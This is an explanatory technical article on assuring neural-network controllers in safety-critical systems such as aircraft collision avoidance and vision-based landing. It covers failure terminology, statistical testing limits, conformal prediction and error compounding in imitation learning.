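# Assuring learned controllers in safety-critical systems: output monitoring and analysis of internal structure

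## What is a learned controller, and what would assure it?

Aircraft, cars, nuclear reactors and hospital ventilators are safety-critical systems, meaning that a malfunction can injure people or seriously damage property or the environment. Most of them contain logic that turns sensor measurements into commands for actuators such as motors and valves. Engineers have traditionally written that logic by hand. A learned controller does the same job, but its behaviour comes from training, in which an algorithm adjusts the component's internal numbers until its outputs fit a set of examples or earn a high reward by trial and error. The trial-and-error method is called reinforcement learning. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes its product as a control law, a map from observed states to control actions. The term "learned controller" also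 covers a component that supplies the estimates on which commands depend, even if it issues no commands itself.

Control engineers call the physical system being controlled, such as an aircraft, the plant. The controller and the plant form a closed loop. The controller's output changes the plant's state, sensors measure the new state, and that measurement becomes the controller's next input. A controller's outputs therefore help determine its later inputs.

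### Two networks

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers first computed a large table of scores for possible advisories. Seven variables describe an encounter with another aircraft, the intruder: the distance to it, two angles, two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. For each of 120 million combinations of values, the table holds a score for each of five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The table needs over 2 GB of storage, too much for certified avionics. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) trained a 2.4 MB neural network to approximate and replace it. The network's output affects its later inputs, because a turn changes the distance and the angles, and each advisory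 becomes the "previous advisory" in the next input.

A neural network is a function made of layers of simple arithmetic. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, analysed a version of the system that splits the work among 45 networks, each with five inputs, five outputs and 300 nodes spread over six hidden layers, the layers between input and output. Each node multiplies the values from the layer before by fixed numbers, the weights, adds one more number, the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. The activation function here is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(*x*) = max(0, *x*), which leaves positive values alone and turns negative ones into zero. For a whole layer *i*, with its values in a vector *V*, its weights in a matrix *W* and its biases in a vector *B*, the rule is

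*V*ᵢ = ReLU(*W*ᵢ *V*ᵢ₋₁ + *B*ᵢ).

For example, a toy network might have one input *x*, two hidden nodes that compute max(0, *x*) and max(0, −*x*), and an output that subtracts the second from the first. The output always equals *x*. Anyone can check this by hand, though it isn't obvious from the weights. Katz and colleagues consider such manual reasoning impossible for large networks.

Training starts from random weights. The algorithm computes the network's outputs for known cases, measures how far they are from the desired outputs as a single number, the loss, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. With mean squared error as the loss, Julian and colleagues got accurate scores, but where the table recommended a turn, their network picked the same turn only 72–74% of the time, because the best and second-best scores are often close together. A loss that penalised underestimates of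 the best advisory and overestimates of the others more heavily raised agreement to 90–94%.

A controller's output error is the difference between its output and a reference output for the same input. Here, the table is the reference. As the example shows, the error can look quite different depending on whether it is measured in scores or in advisories. Both figures are also averages over many states, so neither gives the worst-case error.

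The other example is a network that Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) trained in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*. It takes a single camera image from a landing approach and returns the positions in the image of four runway keypoints, such as the corners. An ordinary geometric calculation then compares these positions with the known shape of the runway to work out where the camera is. From several kilometres away, the runway may be less than ten pixels wide, and an error of more than two pixels can shift the position estimate by hundreds of metres, mostly along the flight path. The network divides the image into a 16 × 16 grid of patches and computes a vector of 384 numbers for each. These vectors are an internal representation, meaning values that a network computes between its input and its output.

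Such a network is meant to work only under stated conditions, which engineers call its operational design domain. In a related runway-detection case, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) assumes an aircraft inside a defined approach cone, a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, and clear daylight.

### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions of failure, error and fault in dependable computing. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the actual or presumed cause of an error.

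Suppose that a set of training images contains no runways in low sun. This gap leaves a fault in the network, which can lie dormant for years. On one evening approach, the network places a keypoint ten pixels from the true corner, and the landing system now contains an error. If a cross-check against another navigation source rejects the estimate, the error causes no failure, as is the case for many errors. If nothing catches it and the aircraft touches down short of the runway, the landing system has failed. These labels also depend on where one draws the system boundary. For a team responsible only for the network, the misplaced keypoint is already a failure, and a component's failure is a fault in the larger system.

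"Output error" is the difference between a network's output and its reference value. A keypoint half a pixel off has a non-zero output error and may harm nobody. A network that reproduces a flawed table perfectly has no output error but can still steer an aircraft into an intruder. The definition of failure covers the second case, because Avižienis and colleagues also count it as a failure when a system meets an inadequate specification. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1* (1982), a circular from the US aviation regulator, uses "error" differently again, for a mistake in specification, design, production, maintenance or operation, which is closer to a fault in the sense above.

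### One in a billion hours

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, reserve "assurance" for a rationally justified claim that failures will stay below some bound, so making a system more reliable does not by itself assure it. Engineers set out the justification in an assurance case, or safety case, a structured argument from evidence to the claim that the system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment.

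The required bound depends on how severe the harm would be. For large commercial aircraft, the usual figure is about one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ flight hours. Bloomfield and Rushby derive it from the rule that no such failure should be expected in the whole operational life of all aircraft of one type. A modern type makes perhaps 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights of around 90 minutes each, so one failure across all of them is a rate of roughly 10⁻⁹ per hour. The International Federation of Airworthiness instead starts from a limit of 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour for all of an aircraft's systems together and divides it among about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, which gives a limit of about 10⁻⁹ per hour for each condition.

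Valentin and colleagues put the actual rate of fatal airline accidents within one to two orders of magnitude of the target. Cars are much worse, with a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles in the United States. But Bloomfield and Rushby think it plausible that the public will want self-driving cars to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers, which would bring them into the aviation range or beyond it.

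Designers of such a system divide the permitted risk among its subsystems, so a learned component need not meet the whole target alone. Its bound can be looser if something else reliably catches its mistakes. Even so, failure rates near 10⁻⁹ per hour are far too low to demonstrate by testing alone, so most of the confidence has to come from other sources.

### Trust through understanding, and how training interrupts it

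Assurance for conventional avionics comes from knowing how the system works. Goodloe, a NASA researcher, describes the usual process in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*. Engineers gather requirements and analyse hazards, then write a functional specification that states precisely what output the system should give for each input. They refine the specification step by step into an architecture and then into code, showing at each step which requirement the new piece serves. The program is correct if, whenever it runs from a state where a stated initial condition ψ holds, it ends in a state where the requirement φ holds. Tests check the program against φ, and coverage measures record how much of the code the tests exercised. The coding rules are conservative and even ban recursion, because a simple program is easier to analyse. Bloomfield and Rushby add that engineers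 must also show that any code that doesn't serve a requirement does no harm.

From this evidence, engineers conclude that the system probably contains few faults or none, and so will seldom fail. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, argues that safety cases exist so that the people who accept a risk can show that they understand it. He also reports a complaint from several US government agencies that investment in producing software has outstripped investment in understanding it for decades. The contrast with neural networks therefore holds for conventional software built to the strictest standards, but plenty of ordinary software is poorly understood too.

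Training removes the middle of the chain. In a machine-learned system, as Goodloe puts it, "the data is the algorithm". Engineers choose the examples, the architecture and the loss, but nobody derives an individual weight from a requirement, and a reviewer can't point to the part of an advisory network that implements "turn right when an intruder closes in from the left". Coverage also loses most of its meaning, since testers can easily activate every node in a network but learn little from doing so.

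The collision-avoidance network loses less than the runway network. Engineers know how to build collision avoidance by conventional means, and Goodloe names ACAS Xu as a case where they can write usable specifications for testing the network or checking it in flight. For the runway network, nobody can define a runway in terms of pixel values. The labelled images serve as the specification, and the National Academies point out that it will always be incomplete because no one can collect every possible input. Engineers then have to assume that the network behaves smoothly between the examples, roughly that in-between inputs will get in-between answers. A network can also learn the wrong cue. The National Academies mention a classifier for telling bears from dogs that used snow in the background as evidence for a bear. If the test pictures have the same snow in them, testing won't expose the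 problem.

### Guard the network, or vouch for it

There are two broad responses, which Bloomfield and Rushby call the dependability perspective and the trustworthiness perspective. People who take the dependability perspective trust the learned part as little as possible and surround it with guards, separate components that check its outputs or the state of the plant at run time and override it when the system risks breaching a limit. People who take the trustworthiness perspective try to assure the learned part itself through careful training, analysis and examination. The two perspectives are ends of a spectrum, and positions along it differ in how much the safety case relies on the network's good behaviour, from not at all to fully.

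An unmanned aircraft that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace is a clear example of the guarded approach. A network flies the aircraft unless the aircraft is about to leave that airspace, in which case a conventional guidance system takes over. A conventional navigation system supplies the position. The safety case for staying inside therefore requires very few assumptions about the network.

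Bloomfield and Rushby favour this end of the spectrum, mainly because they think strong assurance needs a near-complete understanding of how a critical component works, which they judge infeasible for neural networks at present. They consider research linking clusters of artificial neurons to recognisable concepts still well short of what assurance requires. A guarded architecture avoids this problem because a simple, well-understood guard can support a strong claim about the whole system even if the claim about the network is weak. Industry already has experience of this from using off-the-shelf software of uncertain origin in critical systems. Bloomfield and Rushby also complain that people who work on trustworthiness often fail to assess realistically what harm could result and how much confidence is needed that it will be prevented.

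The argument from understanding is about the state of the art, so new methods could weaken it. The argument from architecture depends on having a guard that doesn't itself rely on machine learning, and Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that this is a problem for the preference. A guard for the advisory network could work from the same few distances, angles and speeds as the network does. The runway network produces the measurement, so its guard needs an independent way to locate the aircraft. In a self-driving car, a guard without machine learning may perceive so little that it can only brake hard, and may do so too often. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that both perspectives are necessary. Valentin and colleagues focus more on evidence inside the network, but they too regard a full account of its workings as out of reach, so they test necessary conditions instead.

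### Four objects of evidence

Wherever a safety case sits on the spectrum, each piece of evidence in it concerns something in particular. It may concern the outputs that people or guards observe. It may concern the input–output function, meaning what the network would output for every input in a given set, including inputs that nobody has tried. It may concern the closed loop, that is, where the plant can go over time under the controller. Or it may concern the internal representations. For the two example networks, the questions look like this:

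| Object of the evidence | Advisory network | Runway network |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | How often does the advisory match the table's? | How many pixels lie between the estimated and the true keypoints? |
| Input–output function | Is there any state, among those with the intruder directly ahead, for which the network outputs "clear of conflict"? | Can any small change to a given image move a keypoint by more than a set amount? |
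| Closed loop | Can the two aircraft come too close while one of them follows the advisories? | Can the aircraft leave its approach path while it steers by the estimates? |
| Internal representations | What do the values in the hidden layers stand for? | Do the patch vectors encode runway edges, or haze and colour? |

Answering the question in one row doesn't necessarily answer the question in another. Katz and colleagues proved several statements about the advisory networks' outputs, but left it to future work to show that an aircraft following those advisories avoids collisions.

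## How much can testing a controller's output error establish?

Suppose a test team runs the runway network on 10,000 labelled images and records how far each estimated keypoint lies from the true one. The team might want to claim that the average error in service is below half a pixel, that errors above two pixels occur on fewer than one image in a thousand, or that no error ever exceeds ten pixels. A random sample can support the claims about average error and frequency, each with a stated margin and confidence, but not the claim about the worst error.

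Suppose the network makes large errors on a set of images that makes up a fraction *q* of those it receives in service. The probability that *n* independent tests all miss that set is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If *q* is 1 in 100,000, then 10,000 tests miss it about 90% of the time. When they do, the test results are the same whatever the size of the error on those images, so two networks with identical results on a sample can still behave quite differently outside it.

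Testing can bound a controller's worst error only if engineers also know something about the untested inputs, such as a limit on how quickly the output can change as the input changes. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, rule out such continuity assumptions for conventional software, where a tiny change in input can make the output jump. A ReLU network's scores don't jump, but they can change very steeply, and the advisory chosen from them does jump when the second-best score overtakes the best. Engineers have to prove any limit on the rate of change, because test results alone don't establish one.

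### Bounding the average

Hoeffding's inequality, a result in probability theory from 1963, gives the margin for an average. Take *n* independent errors, scaled so that each lies between 0 and 1. The probability that the true average exceeds the sample average by ε or more is at most e^(−2*n*ε²). Setting this probability equal to δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(1/δ) / 2*n*).

For 10,000 tests and 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the margin is about 0.012. A measured average of 0.030 would support the claim that the true average is below 0.042. The formula works for any distribution of errors, but the errors must have a known maximum. For the runway network, the team could count every error above 20 pixels as 20, and the margin would then be about 0.24 pixels. Halving the margin takes four times as many tests.

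A small average error is weak evidence of safety. An average of half a pixel could come from perfect estimates on 39 of 40 images and a 20-pixel error on the other. Because an error of a few pixels can make the position estimate very inaccurate, the frequency of large errors matters much more here than the average.

### Bounding the frequency of failures

To bound a frequency, the team first decides what counts as a failed test, for example any keypoint error above two pixels. Let *p* be the probability that a randomly chosen test fails. Then *n* independent tests all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* for which a clean run still has a 5% chance satisfies

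(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, or *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If the true failure probability were higher, the chance that all *n* tests would pass would be less than 5%. When they do all pass, the team can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about 3/*n*. Ten thousand passes give a bound of 0.0003, far tighter than the 0.012 from Hoeffding's inequality, which has to hold for every possible distribution of errors. A single failure loosens the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

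The same reasoning applies to hours of operation. A system that fails at a constant rate λ per hour survives *t* hours with probability e^(−λ*t*), so *t* failure-free hours support an upper bound of 3/*t* on λ. Showing that a system meets the aviation target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour would therefore take about 3 × 10⁹ failure-free hours, or roughly 340,000 years.

Bloomfield and Rushby give a lower figure, about 10⁹ hours or 115,000 years, because they ask for less. Their estimate rests on a result that Littlewood and Strigini derive for an observer who starts with no information about the failure rate. After *t*₀ failure-free hours, this observer should assign a probability of

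*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

to surviving another *t* hours. When *t* equals *t*₀, the answer is one half, so 10⁹ clean hours give only even odds of another 10⁹. For a 95% chance of another 10⁹ hours, the observer would need 19 × 10⁹ clean hours first. Littlewood and Strigini report that the classical and Bayesian calculations generally agree to within an order of magnitude, unless the observer brings very strong prior confidence from other evidence. Neither calculation makes the test feasible. With 1,000 copies of the system running day and night, even the lower figure takes over a century.

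### Speed, debugging and duplication

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined the obvious ways around this problem and found that none of them reaches the aviation range. They model a program that receives *K* inputs per hour, each with the same small probability *p* of causing a failure. The probability of at least one failure in *t* hours is then

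1 − (1 − *p*)^(*Kt*) ≈ 1 − e^(−*Ktp*).

Their requirement is a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour. A flight control program that reads ten inputs a second would have to fail on fewer than about 3 in 10¹⁵ of them. One copy of a program that just met the requirement would run for over a million years, on average, before failing. Ten thousand copies running at once would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure. A test that stopped at that first failure, with a 5% risk of rejecting a good system, would accept a system that fails ten times as often more than half the time. Waiting for three failures would make the test much better at telling the two systems apart, but it would take an average of 342 years.

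Running tests faster than real time helps in some cases. If each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's formula gives about 16 months of testing for a system that handles one input a day, but 1,900 years for one that handles an input every minute. A protection system that rarely has to act could therefore be testable even though a flight controller isn't. Butler and Finelli add that checking whether an answer is correct often takes longer than producing it.

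Computers have become much faster since then, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), revisiting their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that very extensive simulated testing is now feasible. They argue that other doubts then matter most, especially whether the test harness and the method of judging success can be trusted. If an engineer thinks there is a 1% chance that the simulator leaves out some condition that makes the network fail, a billion simulated flights do not reduce that doubt.

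Another option is to find failures, fix them and extrapolate from the improvement. In one program that Butler and Finelli discuss, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to about 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so progress slows. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system in which nearly twelve times as much testing raised the mean time to failure less than fourfold. They also warn that a fix can introduce a new fault of any severity, which only another long run without failures would rule out. This risk seems worse for a neural network, because the fix is usually more training, which can change every weight.

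Engineers could also build several versions of a program separately and combine their outputs by vote. If three versions each failed independently once in 10⁵ hours, two would fail together only about three times in 10¹⁰ hours. But engineers would need separate evidence that the failures are independent. Butler and Finelli point out that if joint failures occurred once in 10⁷ hours, a century of testing would probably reveal none. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence predicts. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too. Networks trained on the same images, with the same gaps, would probably also tend to fail together.

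Testing can still support more modest targets. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini cited UK nuclear guidelines under which safety-critical software was never assumed to have a failure probability better than 10⁻⁴ per demand, and 30,000 demands without a failure would support that figure at 95% confidence. Later readers thought the two had set a hard limit near 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. In 2011 they denied this and said the limit depends on the system and on the evidence engineers can feasibly collect.

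### Attaching an error interval to each output

If a modest miss rate is acceptable, engineers can use conformal prediction to put an interval around each output. They take *N* labelled examples that were not used in training, sort the errors on these examples from smallest to largest, and pick the one at position (*N* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable miss rate. With 999 images and α = 0.01, this is the 990th smallest error. If that error is 1.8 pixels, a circle of radius 1.8 pixels around each new estimate contains the true keypoint with a probability of at least 99%.

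The proof doesn't depend on how the network works. It requires the old examples and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would leave their joint probability distribution unchanged. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 990 in 1,000 chance of being no larger than the 990th calibration error. If α is below 1/(*N* + 1), the interval becomes infinite. A finite interval that misses only once in a billion outputs therefore needs about a billion examples, so conformal prediction has much the same limitation as counting failures.

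The 99% is an average over inputs. If one in ten approaches is hazy and the rest are clear, the interval could contain the true value for every clear image but for only 90% of the hazy ones. The miss rate in haze would then be 10%, ten times the stated rate.

The coverage guarantee is also an average over the calibration samples the engineer could have drawn, and an unlucky sample gives worse coverage. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter version that subtracts √(ln(1/δ)/(2*N*)), the margin from Hoeffding's inequality, from α before picking the error. To claim a 5% miss rate with 95% confidence from 10,000 examples, the engineer would have to calibrate for about 3.8%.

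In control, successive inputs depend on each other. A hundred frames from one landing share the same weather and runway, so they don't count as a hundred exchangeable examples. Engineers can treat whole runs as the examples and calibrate each time step separately, dividing the allowed miss rate α among the steps. For a 5% miss rate over 100 steps, each step gets 0.05%, which requires at least 1,999 recorded runs and tends to give very wide intervals.

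*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to narrow these error bounds. It models a perception network's output as the true quantity plus an error, *y* = *g*(*x*) + *v*, where *x* is the state of the plant, and uses conformal prediction to bound *v*. The error often varies with the state. For instance, a camera image may blur at high speed, and the beams of a lidar, a laser distance sensor, may reflect badly at certain angles. The method therefore uses a search algorithm to divide the possible states into regions, and calculates a separate bound for each region while keeping the overall confidence for the whole run. It then uses these bounds to calculate all the states the plant could reach.

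They tested this on Mountain Car, a simulated benchmark in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, using camera images as input, and on a one-tenth-scale racing car with lidar. In both cases, the set of reachable states was significantly smaller than with an earlier method whose bounds vary only with time. The result is a probability statement about future runs whose starting states and perception errors follow the same distributions as the recorded ones. It assumes a known model of the plant and a fixed controller.

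Changing the controller undermines the guarantee, because it also changes the inputs. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car and a pedestrian. Engineers record how far pedestrians stray from their predicted paths near a slow car, then use the resulting interval to plan a faster drive. But pedestrians react differently to a fast car, so the old recordings don't represent the new situation. If the engineers collect new recordings, the interval changes, and so does the plan based on it.

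Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues propose updating the plan in small steps. The car starts with a cautious safety distance and collects data under its current plan. Before each update, the method widens the newly calibrated distance by the most that the update could alter the pedestrian's path. They demonstrate this on a car–pedestrian example and a quadcopter. The extra width depends on an assumed limit to how strongly the pedestrian can react to the car, and that limit is hard to establish for real pedestrians.

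### What the tests have to be like

All these calculations assume that the tests resemble service conditions. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, even for a modest target such as 10⁻³, testers have to select inputs at random from the operational profile (the probability distribution of inputs in service), and the test harness has to reproduce the real environment.

An error in the profile can make the estimated failure rate badly wrong. Suppose the runway network fails on one hazy image in a thousand and one clear image in a million. If 1% of the test images are hazy, the expected failure rate in testing is about 11 per million. If 10% of the images in service are hazy, the actual rate is about 101 per million. More tests from the same wrong profile would only estimate the 11 per million more precisely. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that the reliability of ordinary software also depends on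 its environment, and that they knew of no way to convert a figure from one environment to another.

A person or program must also judge correctly whether each test passed. The advisory network's outputs can easily be checked against the table it replaced, though the table itself can be wrong. The runway network's outputs have to be checked against labels, and a label that is off by two pixels can turn a failure into a pass.

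The last assumption is that the future will be like the past. This may not hold, because cameras age and airports repaint their runways. Bloomfield and Rushby also want an analysis of the software, system components and test equipment for effects that build up over time, such as accumulated internal state.

### Estimating the reliability of a learned component

For a network that classifies inputs, the usual machine-learning measure of accuracy becomes a reliability figure once the operational profile enters the calculation. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, define the generalisation error of a network *N* as

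*G* = Σ 1[*N*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*)] · *O*(*x*),

where *f*(*x*) is the correct answer, *O*(*x*) is the probability of meeting input *x* in service, and the bracketed term is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. This equals the probability of failure on a random demand, a standard measure in safety engineering, if every wrong answer counts as a failure. A classifier that is 98% accurate under the operational profile has a failure probability of 0.02, or 200 times the nuclear figure of 10⁻⁴.

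Bensalem and colleagues think ultra-high reliability is difficult but possible for conventional systems with specifications, and unlikely for learned models. They think failures in learned models are too easy to find for anyone to expect a perfect one in a real application. Some of the error comes from the task, since no amount of training will make a network agree with two people who label the same image differently. They argue for statistical guarantees that engineers can extend from the component to the whole system.

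Plain testing estimates *G* one input at a time. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2022), Dong, Huang and colleagues try to get more from each labelled example by adding evidence of local robustness, that is, whether a network gives the same answer throughout a small region around an input. Many robustness checks test only whether the region contains any wrong answer. Dong and colleagues estimate the proportion of the region that the network gets wrong, since some risk is tolerable in every practical application.

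Their method divides the input space into small cells and estimates how often inputs in service will fall into each cell and what share of the cell the network misclassifies. Multiplying the two numbers for each cell and adding up the products gives the probability of misclassification per random input. Suppose one group of cells receives 70% of the inputs and has no errors, another receives 29% with one error in 10,000, and a third receives 1% with one error in 20. The total is about 5 in 10,000, and nearly all of it comes from the third group. A test team could easily undersample those cells, and a small mistake about how often inputs fall into them would change the result substantially.

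The gain over plain testing depends on Dong and colleagues' assumption that inputs with different correct answers lie at least some minimum distance apart, so the label of one example also holds for its close neighbours. This saves labelling, but the evidence then depends on that distance. For images, an assessor also has far too many cells to examine, so must sample them and estimate the operational profile over thousands of pixel values.

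Dong and colleagues applied the approach to simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle. They estimated a classifier's probability of error per input. To convert this into a controller's failure rate per hour, an engineer would still need to know how errors cluster on successive inputs and how many consecutive errors the plant can tolerate.

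## Can two controllers with the same output error behave differently?

How much error a plant can tolerate depends on what the closed loop does with it. Take a plant whose state is a single number *x*, its distance from a target. At each time step, the next state is

*x*′ = 1.2*x* + *u*,

where *u* is the controller's command. With no command, the distance grows by 20% per step. A reference controller that outputs *u* = −0.9*x* makes the next state 0.3*x*, so the plant loses 70% of its distance at every step.

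### What a worst-case bound shows

Suppose a learned controller replaces the reference, and its output never differs from −0.9*x* by more than 0.05. The next state is then at most 0.3|*x*| + 0.05 from the target. A plant that starts at 2 is within 0.65 of the target after one step, 0.245 after two and 0.124 after three, and it ends up within 0.05/0.7, or about 0.07. These bounds hold for any controller that stays within the error limit, regardless of its internal structure.

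A small output error guarantees that the plant stays near the reference trajectory only if the reference loop is contracting, which means that every step brings any two states closer together. If each step shrinks the distance between them to at most ρ times its previous value, with ρ < 1, and the controller's error never shifts the next state by more than ε, the plant eventually stays within ε/(1 − ρ) of the reference trajectory. Without contraction, small errors can add up. For example, suppose a plant's next state is 1.2*x* + *u*, where *x* is its current state and *u* is the controller's output. A reference controller that outputs −0.2*x* holds the plant wherever it is, and a constant error of 0.05 then moves it five units in 100 steps. The error limit also has to hold in every state the plant can reach, including untested ones.

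### What an average hides

A learned controller could match the reference exactly except when *x* is between 2 and 2.1, where it outputs −0.2*x*. One test input in 10,000 falls in that interval. The error there is about 1.4, so it raises the average error by about 0.00014. A random sample of 10,000 tests would miss the interval 37% of the time.

Inside the interval, the next state is 1.2*x* − 0.2*x* = *x*, so every state there is a fixed point. If the plant starts in the interval, or a gust pushes it there, it stays in the same state. A controller that is wrong by 0.00014 in every state has the same average error, but it brings the plant to within 0.0002 of the target.

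The fault also changes how long the plant stays in the interval. Suppose the test inputs came from 100-step runs under the reference controller, which moves the plant from 2 to 0.6 in one step. Each visit then lasts one step. Since one test input in 10,000 falls in the interval, one run in 100 includes a visit. If those runs start in the interval, the learned controller keeps the plant there for all 100 steps. One input in 100 then falls in the interval, and the average error in service is 0.014, a hundred times the average in testing. As in the example of the pedestrian who reacts to a faster car, data recorded under one controller may not represent the inputs another will receive.

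### Limiting how fast the error can change

An evenly spaced grid of tests would find this particular fault, because a spacing of 0.01 puts about ten test points in the interval. A narrower fault could still fit between two points. To rule that out, engineers need a limit *L* on how much the error can change per unit of *x*. If the test points are *h* apart, no state between them is more than *h*/2 from the nearest one. An error of at most ε at every test point therefore gives a worst-case error of at most

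ε + *Lh*/2.

With ε = 0.04, *L* = 2 and *h* = 0.01, the worst-case error is 0.05. About 600 tests would cover every state from −3 to 3 and justify the earlier conclusion that the plant ends up within 0.07 of its target. For the error to reach 1.4 between two test points, it would have to rise by 1.36 over a distance of 0.005, a rate of 272 per unit.

Establishing *L* is most of the difficulty. The reference output changes by 0.9 per unit, so *L* is at most 0.9 plus the network's steepest slope. Engineers have to prove a limit on that slope or build one into the network. The grid can also require too many tests. With 600 points along each of the advisory network's five inputs, it would have about 8 × 10¹³ points. If the input is an image, every pixel adds a dimension.

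### How imitation errors compound

Many learned controllers imitate an expert, either a person or a slower program. Engineers usually test such a controller on states that the expert reached, but in service its own outputs determine which states it reaches. Suppose that along the expert's path the controller picks a different action from the expert with an average probability of ε per step. If mistakes had no lasting effect, a run of *T* steps would contain *T*ε of them on average. But one mistake can take the plant to states that the expert never visited, where the controller may keep making mistakes. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that if each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, the controller's total penalty can exceed the expert's by as much as *T*²ε.

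The stuck controller reaches this limit. With ε = 1/10,000 and *T* = 100, one run in 100 goes wrong at its first step and stays wrong for all 100 steps, so the average is one bad step per run, which equals *T*²ε. If the plant had recovered immediately, the average would have been 0.01.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger ("dataset aggregation"). Engineers run the learned controller, record the states it reaches, ask the expert what it would have done in each, add the answers to the training data and train again. After enough rounds, the extra loss is roughly *uT*ε, where ε is now the error on the controller's own states and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over afterwards. When the expert recovers within a few steps, *u*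 is small and the extra loss grows only in proportion to *T*. For the scalar plant, a few stuck runs would add hundreds of examples from the faulty interval to the training data. The drawback is that engineers have to run an unfinished controller, which for an aircraft means using a simulator.

These results count each action as right or wrong. That suits a choice among five advisories, but a steering angle almost never equals the expert's exactly, so ε would be close to 1 even for a very accurate controller and the bound would be useless. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, found that errors can compound much more severely when commands vary continuously.

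A simplified version of the argument uses two possible plants, *x*′ = 1.2*x* + *u* and *x*′ = −1.2*x* + *u*. The expert knows which one it is controlling and holds the state at zero, so the demonstrations contain only zeros for both plants. Close to zero, a smooth controller behaves roughly like *u* = *kx* plus a constant. The first plant then multiplies any deviation by 1.2 + *k* at each step, and the second by −1.2 + *k*. For any *k*, at least one of these factors has magnitude at least 1.2, so on one of the two plants a tiny error grows by at least 20% per step.

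Their main theorem covers plants that seem much safer, because they settle both without control and under the expert. A smooth controller that matches the corrections in the demonstrations destabilises one of two candidate plants. Sending no commands would be safe but wouldn't match those corrections. Over *H* steps, the error is at least proportional to 1.05^*H* times the error on the expert's states, until it reaches a ceiling. The factor is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. For some plants that are unstable without control, the factor is 2^*H* for every learning method that sees only demonstrations.

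Simchowitz and colleagues also trained controllers on one of these constructed plants. During a single training run, the validation loss (the error on demonstrations held back from training) fell while the controller's performance on the plant got worse. Random commands did better than every learned controller, because the plant settles by itself and the random errors didn't accumulate.

The theorems show that such plants exist, not that a given aircraft is one of them. They also assume that the learner doesn't know how the plant responds to commands. Aircraft designers usually have a good model of that response, and could in principle accept only controllers that stabilise the modelled aircraft. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the learned loop itself contracts, the error on the expert's states limits the extra cost of a run. Their formula gives a multiplier of about four with the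 reference controller's figures for the scalar plant. The stuck controller fails the contraction condition because two states inside the faulty interval never get closer together.

The exponential growth also disappears if the demonstrations cover the states around the expert's path densely and smoothly enough. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) suggests adding noise to the expert's commands so that the demonstrations include recoveries, and concludes that there is then no need to query the expert repeatedly. It also supports action chunking, in which the controller outputs several commands at once and carries them out before observing the plant again. This works when the plant is stable enough to go without corrections for a few steps.

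### Prediction error and driving

Self-driving developers score the same controllers in two ways. An open-loop test compares a controller's planned path with the path a human driver took in a recording. A closed-loop test lets the controller drive, usually in a simulator. According to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), the scores disagree partly because the controller leaves the human's path when it drives, but also because open-loop tests often penalise reasonable alternatives and the recorded traffic doesn't react. A controller can therefore drive safely despite a large open-loop error, or dangerously despite a small one.

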